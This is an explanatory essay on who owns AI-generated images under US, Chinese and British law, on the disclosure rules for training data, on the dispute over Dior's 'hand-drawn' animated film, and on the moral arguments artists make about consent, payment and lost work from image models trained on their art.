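A company that owns the copyright in every picture it trains on avoids most disputes over training, but it does not automatically own the pictures its model makes. In the United States, a picture can be copyrighted only if a person authored it.

### The human-authorship requirement

The leading US case concerns *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by a program called the Creativity Machine. Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who invented the program, applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

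In the *Thaler v. Perlmutter* opinion, Judge Millett (2025) relied on how the Copyright Act treats authors. An author can own property, sign a transfer and leave some rights to a widow, widower or children, and most copyrights last for the author's life plus 70 years. Millett accepted that none of these facts is decisive alone. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, were authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. But Millett concluded that together the provisions make sense only if authors are human.

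Thaler pointed out that a company can count as the author of its employees' work. The court answered that the Act lets an employer be "considered the author" of something a person first created, and by Thaler's own account no person had created this picture. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised that argument too late, so the court did not decide it.

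Millett noted that people can still have copyright in work they make with the help of AI. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* argues that the ruling will have little practical effect, because an applicant can name the person who used the AI. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Its refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

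### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office considers what a person contributed to a work, not only whether the registration form names them as its author. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the Office's report, concludes that, with the technology then generally available, writing a prompt, however detailed, does not make someone the author of the result.

The Office compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned work. In a dispute over a sculpture, a court held that ordering the work and giving detailed suggestions did not make the client an author. In another case, a customer who told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a set of maps was the author, because the printer had carried out the instructions mechanically.

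To test how closely a generator follows instructions, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image lacked the highly detailed wood that the prompt also called for. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When given the same prompt a second time, it produced a very different cat.

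Several law professors told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should be enough. Another commenter compared a user who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps adding paint until the picture looks right. The Office replied that a painter controls where the paint goes, while a user who revises a prompt gets a new set of results to choose from. It allowed that better tools might change its conclusion. It also accepted that tools for selecting and changing parts of a generated picture can, in some cases, give a user enough control.

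Jason Allen is challenging the U.S. Copyright Office's approach in a Colorado court. He made a picture with Midjourney in 2022, entering prompts at least 624 times by his own count, and then altered it in Photoshop. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office argues that he could probably have registered his own changes if he had excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. He insisted on registering the whole picture. The Office says it has granted thousands of registrations for works that people made using AI, so its rule often limits what a registration covers without preventing registration.

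### Training a model on your own drawings

The Office's reasoning suggests that drawing a model's training images does not usually make an artist or studio the owner of the pictures the model produces, although some believe it does. Neither the *Thaler* ruling nor the Office's report directly addresses this claim.

Suppose an illustrator trains an adapter on 60 of her own bird drawings and prompts the model for a heron at dusk. She is the author of the drawings and keeps the copyright in them. The adapter makes the new heron look like her work, but she hasn't decided how its neck bends or where the reeds cross its legs. The same adapter and prompt would have produced a different heron from different starting noise. Training the adapter, like writing a prompt, made some pictures more likely than others.

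One law firm told the Office that a person who closely guides a generator through "curated training" might have a claim to joint authorship with the machine. The Office rejected joint authorship but did not discuss the point about training. An artist who makes drawings specially for an adapter, and retrains it until the results look right, has more influence than someone who only types a prompt. But the more tightly the training determines a particular picture, the more closely that picture is likely to resemble one of the training drawings. If the adapter reproduced one of her heron drawings, she would own the copyright because she made the drawing, whether or not she trained the adapter.

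The illustrator has a better claim if she uploads a drawing and it remains visible in the result. In 2023 the Office registered *Rose Enigma* by Kris Kashtanova, who had drawn a mask-like face with roses growing from the head and used AI to make it look realistic. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that are still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips, lighting and shadows that the AI added.

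The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph restyled by an app trained on van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office said that the applicant's photograph was not clearly visible in the result, and that the applicant had too little creative control over how the app produced it.

| What the illustrator does | What US copyright would probably protect |
|---|---|
| Types a prompt into a model trained on her drawings | The training drawings, but not the new picture |
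| Uploads a sketch that remains visible in the result | The visible parts of her sketch |
| Repaints the heron's wings | Her repainting, if it is creative enough |
| Combines generated pictures with her own text in a comic | The text and the creative arrangement, but not each picture |

An artist who is not the author of a picture generated by a model may still be able to stop other people from using it if it shows a distinctive character she owns, but not if it shares only her style.

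An animation studio's copyright in its employees' drawings does not extend to every frame a model makes after training on them. Copyright can still protect a film as a whole when some of its backgrounds are generated, though a rival might be free to copy one of those backgrounds.

### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion was its author and could claim copyright in it. Like the US courts, it required a human author, but it gave more weight to the user's choices than the US Copyright Office does. The man had selected more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, and the court considered the picture an expression of his own judgement.

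Allen made many more attempts, but the Office refused to treat him as the author of the Midjourney image because, in its view, his effort and final choice did not give him control over the details. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. It also did not require the user to have drawn any of Stable Diffusion's training images, so a person who trained a model on their own work would not need that fact to make a similar claim.

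### Generated pictures that nobody can claim

If a developer uses a program to generate a million pictures for training, and nobody directs or edits them, the pictures have no author under the US rule, so the developer cannot use copyright to stop a rival from copying them. Prompts that people wrote may have their own copyright, and so may a person's creative selection and arrangement of the pictures. Automatically keeping the highest-scoring pictures would probably not count as creative selection. The developer would mostly have to rely on contracts or secrecy.

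Other countries may treat such a collection differently. A 1988 British law protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the British government reviewed the law and found no court decision applying it to AI.

A picture without an author can still copy someone else's work. If one of the million pictures shows Elsa from *Frozen*, Disney may have a claim over it even though nobody can own the new parts. The same is true of a picture that reproduces a photograph or that someone made by uploading a drawing and asking for changes. Midjourney's category of training data "not eligible for copyright protection" could therefore include pictures over which other people still have rights. The company that runs the original generator may also forbid customers by contract from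 training competing models on its output.

### What developers must disclose about training data

People who register a copyright in the United States must disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount. The two main laws on training data require developers to describe where the data came from, but not to report whether people made it.

| | EU AI Act public summary | California's AB 2013 |
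|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose models, which can include large image and video generators | Developers of generative systems available to the Californian public and released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and the main web domains, with general descriptions of other sources | A high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners |
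| Size | Broad ranges, such as 1 million to 1 billion images | Number of items, which can be a general range |
| Rights | Whether the developer has licences, and how it respects opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material or are entirely in the public domain, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Generated data | Whether the developer used it, and which models produced it | Whether the developer used synthetic data generation |
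| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |

The European Commission's template requires the most detail about web crawling. A large developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it collected from them, and smaller developers can list fewer. An illustrator might find a popular art site on the list, but her own small website would probably not appear.

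Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the Californian law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued.

The European template requests a general description of the content, such as photographs or visual art, but it does not require developers to state how much of the art was drawn by people rather than generated by a model. A developer can answer "yes" to the question about generated data whether generated images make up one in a million or nine in ten. A developer who answers "no" may still have collected generated pictures from the web without noticing.

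Most studio adapters fall outside both laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model normally has to publish a summary only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. An adapter trained on 40,000 drawings would take far less. AB 2013 can cover fine-tuning, but not when only the studio's own staff use the tool. A studio could therefore advertise a model as "trained only on our animators' drawings" without publishing a summary under either law, although rules against misleading advertising would still apply.

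### The dispute over Dior's "hand-drawn" film

In November 2026 the fashion company Dior released *Christian Dior's Night in Color*, an animated holiday film by Sylvain Chomet, who directed *The Triplets of Belleville*. Dior's creative director, Jonathan Anderson, described it as "all hand-drawn". The trade site Cartoon Brew repeated the description in the original headline of Lang's (2026) article, *Sylvain Chomet Directs Dior's Hand-Drawn Holiday Film*.

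Viewers soon posted frames that they thought showed signs of AI, including characters with six fingers. Two days after the article appeared, Lang (2026) withdrew the description in *Sylvain Chomet’s Dior Ad Faces AI Accusations And We Apologize*. Lang found the evidence compelling but would not report AI use as fact.

Chomet and the film's producer, Aton Soumache, denied that generative AI had made the artwork. Soumache said about 20 artists had worked on the film for seven months and that it was "entirely drawn by artists", according to The A.V. Club's *The Triplets Of Belleville director says AI wasn't used to generate artwork* (2026). But he said they had used "automated interpolation" for "a very small part of the process".

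Some interpolation software uses AI and some does not. Lang (2026) pointed out in *Chomet Denies AI Use In Dior Ad, Cites 'Automated Interpolation'* that neither Chomet nor Soumache named the software. Legouge (2026) wrote in *« Des doigts en trop » dans la pub Dior* that the tools were still unspecified on 9 November.

Soumache's statements are consistent if "drawn by artists" refers to the designs and main drawings, and if software made some of the frames between them. In that case "all hand-drawn" was inaccurate, because it implies that people drew every frame. The phrase "a very small part" is vague because it could refer to frames, shots or working time. For example, software could make half the frames of a short film in one day of a seven-month production.

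The extra fingers are weak evidence of generative AI. Chomet explained that animators may draw six or seven fingers on a hand as it fans out, to suggest movement, much like the smears in other drawn animation. Interpolation could also have caused them. The production team could settle the question for a particular frame by showing the original drawing, on paper or in a file, which should include the extra fingers if an animator drew them.

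To check the whole film, an outside animator would need the original drawings and the exposure sheets, which list the drawing used for each frame. Comparing these with the finished film would show which frames had no original drawing. The name and version of the interpolation software would help show whether it used a generative model. A behind-the-scenes video of people drawing is much weaker evidence, because it can be genuine even if software made many of the frames.

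None of these checks would reveal what the interpolation software was trained on. Even if animators drew all the main poses, the software could have been trained on other studios' cartoons. "Hand-drawn" describes how people made the film and doesn't cover the tools' training data.

### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that describe how it was made and edited. They follow a standard called C2PA, developed by a group of technology and media companies. A camera, drawing program or image generator can write the record, add a digital fingerprint of the file, and sign both with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the two no longer match, and software can detect the change.

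A valid signature on a credential identifies the signer and shows that the signed material has not changed, but the credential may still be false or incomplete. For example, a person could trace a generated picture in a drawing program and get a credential that lists only brushstrokes. Screenshots and some websites also remove credentials, so a picture without one may be human-drawn or generated.

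A credential on a finished animated film would contain little information about individual frames unless the studio had kept the record for each drawing through editing and export. It also would not normally list the training data of any model the studio used.

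## Moral claims that rest on who made the training data

A developer can hold every licence the law requires and still treat artists badly. Artists' moral complaints about training are therefore separate from their legal ones, though people often use the word "theft" for both. The artist Molly Crabapple told *60 Minutes* that generative AI was "the greatest art heist in history". Bonner (2026) replies in *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI* that theft is a legal term about taking property.

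In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze accepts that no artist has lost an original picture and treats "heist" as emphasis. Goetze also sets plagiarism aside, because models seldom copy a whole picture and only some users imitate a particular artist. For Goetze, the main complaint is that developers took artists' labour without asking or paying. People who make this complaint may rely on quite different arguments.

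### Consent

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who is suing several image-generation companies, complains mainly about consent. "That data is my artwork, that's my life," she said in an interview that Goetze quotes. Goetze's version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Artists post pictures online on the understanding that other people will look at them and learn from them.
2. Training an image model is a different use, which most of these artists did not know about or agree to.
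3. Using people's work in ways they have not agreed to, and would expect to be asked about, fails to respect them.
4. Developers who train on artists' work without asking therefore wrong the artists.

The best reply is that artists routinely borrow from one another without asking, and that an unexpected use isn't necessarily wrong. A historian who counts how often painters used blue uses their pictures in a way they probably never imagined, but hardly anyone would say she needed their permission.

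Goetze answers that permission for one purpose does not cover every other purpose. People who share personal details on social media to keep in touch with friends may still object when the platform uses those details for advertising. Fan artists make a similar distinction. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) compared training without consent to "tracing" another fan's drawing, and training with consent to using a publicly available base.

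The historian seems to do nothing wrong partly because her work does not hurt the painters. This suggests that the consent argument depends partly on the harm that training may do. The argument is also weaker for recent pictures, since an artist who posts a drawing today probably knows that a developer may collect it. But many illustrators find clients by showing their work online, so posting a drawing is poor evidence that they agree to training.

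The argument requires a person who could have refused. That person doesn't have to own the copyright, and the work doesn't have to be a drawing, because a photographer could make the same complaint.

### Compensation

Goetze quotes a digital artist who compares AI companies to people who send robots to take a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bakers do real work, but the farmer gets nothing. Goetze supports the comparison with John Locke's theory of property, which leads to an argument for payment:

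1. People own their labour, and so they own what they make with it from materials they are free to use.
2. AI companies used artists' pictures to build valuable products.
3. Anyone who builds a product with other people's property owes them something for it.
4. AI companies therefore owe the artists.

An artist still has the picture after a developer has used it. A developer could also argue that each artist's share is close to nothing. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that each image has only a limited influence on a model's parameters. The report makes this point about whether models store pictures, but it also counts against large individual payments. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators, told the government that few licensing deals benefit individuals and that any payments will be very small.

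This reply is weaker against the claim that artists are owed a debt as a group, because a model depends far more on painters' combined work than on any one painter's. A levy on AI companies that funded grants or pensions for illustrators could repay such a debt without anyone having to measure each illustrator's share.

Clarissou, in an essay on the website Red Sails, criticises artists for defending their work as private property, but accepts that there are good reasons to object to AI's place in systems of exploitation. The criticism exposes a difficulty with Locke's argument. Human labour explains why the artist owned the picture at first, but she can sell her rights. If a publisher has bought them, the argument seems to require the AI company to pay the publisher.

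### Displacement

Paul W Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, objects that AI outputs compete with the people whose work went into them. He calls this "particularly galling" in The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*. As an argument about pictures, it might run:

1. Image models take paid work away from artists.
2. Companies built these models using the artists' own work.
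3. It is unfair to use people's work to take away their living, especially when the gains go to people who are already better off.
4. Building and selling these models is therefore unfair to artists.

There is some evidence for the loss of work, mostly from artists' own reports. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, of whom 54% said AI had reduced their income and 80% believed they were competing with it. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives lower figures for illustrators in the Society of Authors. It reports that 37% had lost earnings to AI and 26% had seen clients cancel or redirect commissions. These figures come from *Brave New World?*, a report by five creators' organisations that were calling for action on AI, according to Creative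 Boom's *Brave New World?*

Membership of the Art Directors Guild, a Hollywood union, fell by 15% between 2022 and 2025, from 3,492 to 2,966. California Globe links the fall to both a shrinking industry and fears about AI, so the fall is weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced.

The strongest reply is that the harm does not depend on the training data. Suppose a company trained a model only on pictures by willing, well-paid artists. An illustrator who lost her clients to that model would be no better off than if the company had trained it on her drawings without permission. Goetze accepts part of this point, arguing that royalties would not correct the unfair loss of opportunities. Photography also displaced most painting without using painters' work, and few people now think photographers wronged painters.

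The argument therefore depends mainly on what happens to living people. It may justify helping artists who lose work or limiting how companies use the models, but it does not show that developers should choose different training pictures. An artist may reasonably feel worse about losing work to a model trained on her own drawings, but that extra complaint is about consent.

### Learning as a student does

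Nina Paley, in *Soul and Intention*, defends AI by arguing that "all creative work is derivative" and that people are imitators too. Paley released the animated film *Sita Sings the Blues* for free copying long before image generators became popular. A fuller version of this defence is:

1. People may learn from other artists' pictures without asking or paying.
2. A model also learns from pictures, and mostly uses what it has learned to make new ones.
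3. The differences between the two do not matter morally.
4. Developers may therefore train models without asking or paying.

The technical claim is broadly right, although models sometimes copy. The weakest step is the claim that the differences do not matter. Goetze replies that human artists learn from a limited number of works and draw slowly, whereas a company can train a model on billions of pictures and then sell new ones faster than any artist can draw them. This reply does not depend on whether a machine can be creative.

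Scale can matter even when nothing is used up. A neighbour who notices when you leave home has done nothing wrong, but a company that records when everyone in town leaves home may have, even though each of its observations is just as trivial.

The defence also compares the student with the model, but the more relevant comparison is with the company, which decides to collect the pictures and owns the result. A student's education benefits the student, who may later become a colleague of the artists she learned from. AI also benefits people who never learned to draw, as defenders can point out, but that does not by itself settle what a company owes to artists.

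### Four hard cases

The table applies the arguments to cases in which human making, ownership and harm to living artists come apart.

| Training pictures | Consent | Compensation | Displacement | Student defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings by people who died long ago | Nobody to ask | No maker to pay | Living painters may lose work | Hardly needed |
| Drawings that employees made for a studio | Depends on what they understood when they signed | The studio owns the drawings, but wages may not have covered this use | Strong if the model replaces them | Weak, because the studio is building a tool to do their jobs |
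| A few pictures bought from a living artist | Selling a picture is not agreeing to training | She received only the price of the pictures | Strong if the buyer competes for her clients | Strong for private practice |
| Another model's imitations of an artist | Indirect | Indirect | The same as if the developer had used her drawings | No stronger than for the first model |

In a note on an older type of image generator, Goetze argues that training on public-domain pictures, or on pictures used with their makers' permission, would avoid the ethical faults of current models. The argument holds for consent and compensation. But if a model trained only on dead painters' work became good enough to replace living painters, Goetze's objection about lost opportunities would still apply.

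The purchased pictures matter in practice because, as Ren and colleagues point out, restricting training data may not protect a style that a model can learn from a few examples. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on three prints to make birthday cards is doing much the same as a fan who copies the artist's style in a sketchbook. If an advertising agency trains the same adapter and offers the results to the artist's clients, the training is identical but the effect on the artist is much worse.

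Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, users found that they could produce good fantasy scenes by adding the name of the Polish fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt, without having to buy his pictures. Goetze reports that Rutkowski and other artists noticed less interest in their commissioned work, and that Stability AI disabled the use of his name after he objected publicly.

In the last case, no person drew any of the training files. If the artists' complaint required human-drawn files, a developer could avoid it by generating a thousand imitations with one model and training another on them. The artist could lose the same clients either way. The second developer has also knowingly benefited from what the first one did, like a baker who knowingly buys flour made from stolen wheat. For this complaint, the connection to a living artist matters more than whether a person made the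 files.

### Artists who work for studios

An artist who makes drawings for hire does not own them. In Variety VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*, the storyboard artist Sam Tung, who served on the Animation Guild's negotiating committee, accepts that a studio can do what it wants with drawings it has paid for. But he worries that if artists' character designs and storyboards improve a system that later does their jobs, they are "effectively digging" their own graves.

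Jon Lam, a senior storyboard artist at Riot Games, wants contracts to distinguish between "delivering an asset and delivering a digital version of your skills". The article compares this with actors' objections to studios reusing scans of their bodies indefinitely. A designer paid for ten characters has not obviously agreed to supply the next hundred, any more than an actor who agrees to appear in one film has agreed to appear in all the sequels.

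The Animation Guild tried to restrict training on its members' work, but the contract described in the article did not include that restriction. The contract also did not let members refuse to use generative AI, though it required producers to meet with artists who had concerns. The Concept Art Association, an advocacy group, hired a lawyer to write contract terms for individual artists, but Tung doubted that studios would accept a complete ban on training.

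Studios can reply that they paid for the drawings, took the financial risk and have always used old drawings to guide new work. The lawyer Meeka Bondy makes the legal version of this point in the article. She says fine-tuning on a studio's own material reduces the studio's legal risk because it adds only material the studio owns or has rights to, but she acknowledges that the base model can still cause legal problems. Hiroshi Kawakami of the anime studio K&K Design told Lee that AI plays a "supporting" role and cannot replace human visual judgement.

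Some Japanese studios also have trouble finding staff. Lee cites a 2024 industry report in which pay below the minimum wage was common. But if poor pay is causing the shortage, AI may help studios avoid raising wages.

The studios' case is strongest when artists know about the training before they accept a job and can negotiate a price for it. It is much weaker for older drawings. An animator who signed a contract in 1995 could hardly have asked for extra money in case a machine learned from her work, and when studios reused old drawings in the past, they still needed someone to draw new ones. Paying her separately for training would help answer this complaint, but it would not save her job.

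### Opting out, opting in and licensing as a group

Under an opt-out system, developers may use a picture unless someone objects. An opt-in system requires them to get agreement first. With collective licensing, an organisation agrees terms on behalf of many artists and divides the money among them.

Opt-out systems assume that artists know how to object. One common method is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages web crawlers should not visit. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 59% of the artists it surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. After a short explanation, almost all understood the basic idea, but 77% of them doubted that AI companies would obey it.

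*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined about 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites of all kinds. Only 1.3% opted out of AI training, with national rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The true rates may be higher, because the site lists came from a web crawler and left out sites that had blocked it.

Many of these opt-outs came from the default settings of web platforms rather than from site owners. In the Czech Republic, defaults produced 78% of them. Between 60% and 95% of sites had the opt-out on platforms that turned it on by default, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to turn it on themselves. An artist's failure to opt out is therefore poor evidence that the artist agrees, and an opt-out may be poor evidence that the artist objects.

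The same inertia would affect an opt-in system. If artists opted in at a rate of 2.1%, developers would keep about 4 million of the 191 million images with artwork that Ren and colleagues estimated were in one LAION collection. Some of the artists left out would have agreed if asked directly. Still, an opt-in system avoids treating silence as permission. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for a finer-grained version, which could, for example, let an artist allow research but refuse advertising.

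In surveys, many creators say they like the idea of collective licensing. In a poll by DACS, a British organisation that manages artists' rights, 84% said they would sign up for a licensing scheme that paid them, according to Copyright Agency's *UK artists want better regulation of AI* (2024). But The Independent reports that the poll went to 180,000 members and received 1,000 responses, a response rate below 1%. In a survey of 13,574 British writers, about 81% welcomed the idea, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. These figures show interest in licensing, but not how many people would sign up after seeing the terms.

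A collective licence saves artists from negotiating individually with AI companies, but it does not remove the problem of consent. A licence that covers only artists who join is a form of opt-in, while one that also covers everyone else unless they object has the same weakness as other opt-outs.

The British government originally preferred to allow AI training on copyrighted work unless the rights holder opted out. Of about 10,000 online responses to its consultation, 3% supported this, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 7% wanted no change, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Many people sent template answers written by campaigners, so the figures do not measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan and decided not to intervene in the licensing market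 for the time being.

### What artists say they want

Artists agree more on whether developers should disclose their use of art and ask permission than on whether they should pay for it. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 artists and found that 80% wanted developers to disclose in detail the art they used. About 62% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 45% saw them as a positive development, and 22% agreed with both statements.

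Half of these artists said they did not need payment, though many cared about who else profited. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) breaks down the answers of 252 artists in more detail. The most common choice, at 22%, was to take no payment as long as no company used the work for profit. Another 20% would donate their work freely. About 35% chose some kind of payment, such as a flat fee or a share of revenue. A paid commercial licence would not satisfy the artists who object to any use for profit.

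In the DACS poll, by contrast, 94% thought artists should be paid, and 95% thought developers should ask first. The difference is unsurprising, because DACS manages artists' rights and its members probably care more than most about payment. Credit had almost as much support, at 93%. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 creative workers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* and also treat credit as separate from consent and compensation.

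In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 99% of respondents disliked generative AI, much stronger opposition than Lovato and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through social media and the first author's contacts, and they acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work may have attracted people with strong negative views. Their respondents had also shown evidence of professional work or come through trusted contacts, while Lovato and colleagues accepted anyone who identified as an artist. The two results therefore do not show how opinion changed over time.

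### Whether viewers care

Experiments show that people value a picture more when they believe a person made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes one in which participants liked the same paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made, and rated them lower for beauty, profundity and worth. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) describes four other studies, with 1,708 participants, in which the preference for human work was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

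A preference for human-made work may help some artists keep their clients. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought more customers. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, although people do not always spend what they say they would.

These results concern who made the finished picture. No published experiment appears to have tested whether viewers also care who made the training data. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) comes closest, asking people how far they considered the suppliers of the training data to be authors of a generated picture. Having a personal stake in the pictures made no detectable difference to their answers, but the experiment did not vary what people learned about the training data.

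Novice artists interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to whether the original artists had given permission and been paid. These novices may not be typical of people who only look at a picture or buy a print.

Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same generated pictures and truthfully saying that a model had made them. They would tell one group that the model had learned from licensed drawings, another from drawings taken without permission, and a third from licensed photographs. If the first two groups rated the pictures differently, that would suggest that viewers care about permission. A difference between the first and third groups would suggest that they care whether people drew the training pictures.
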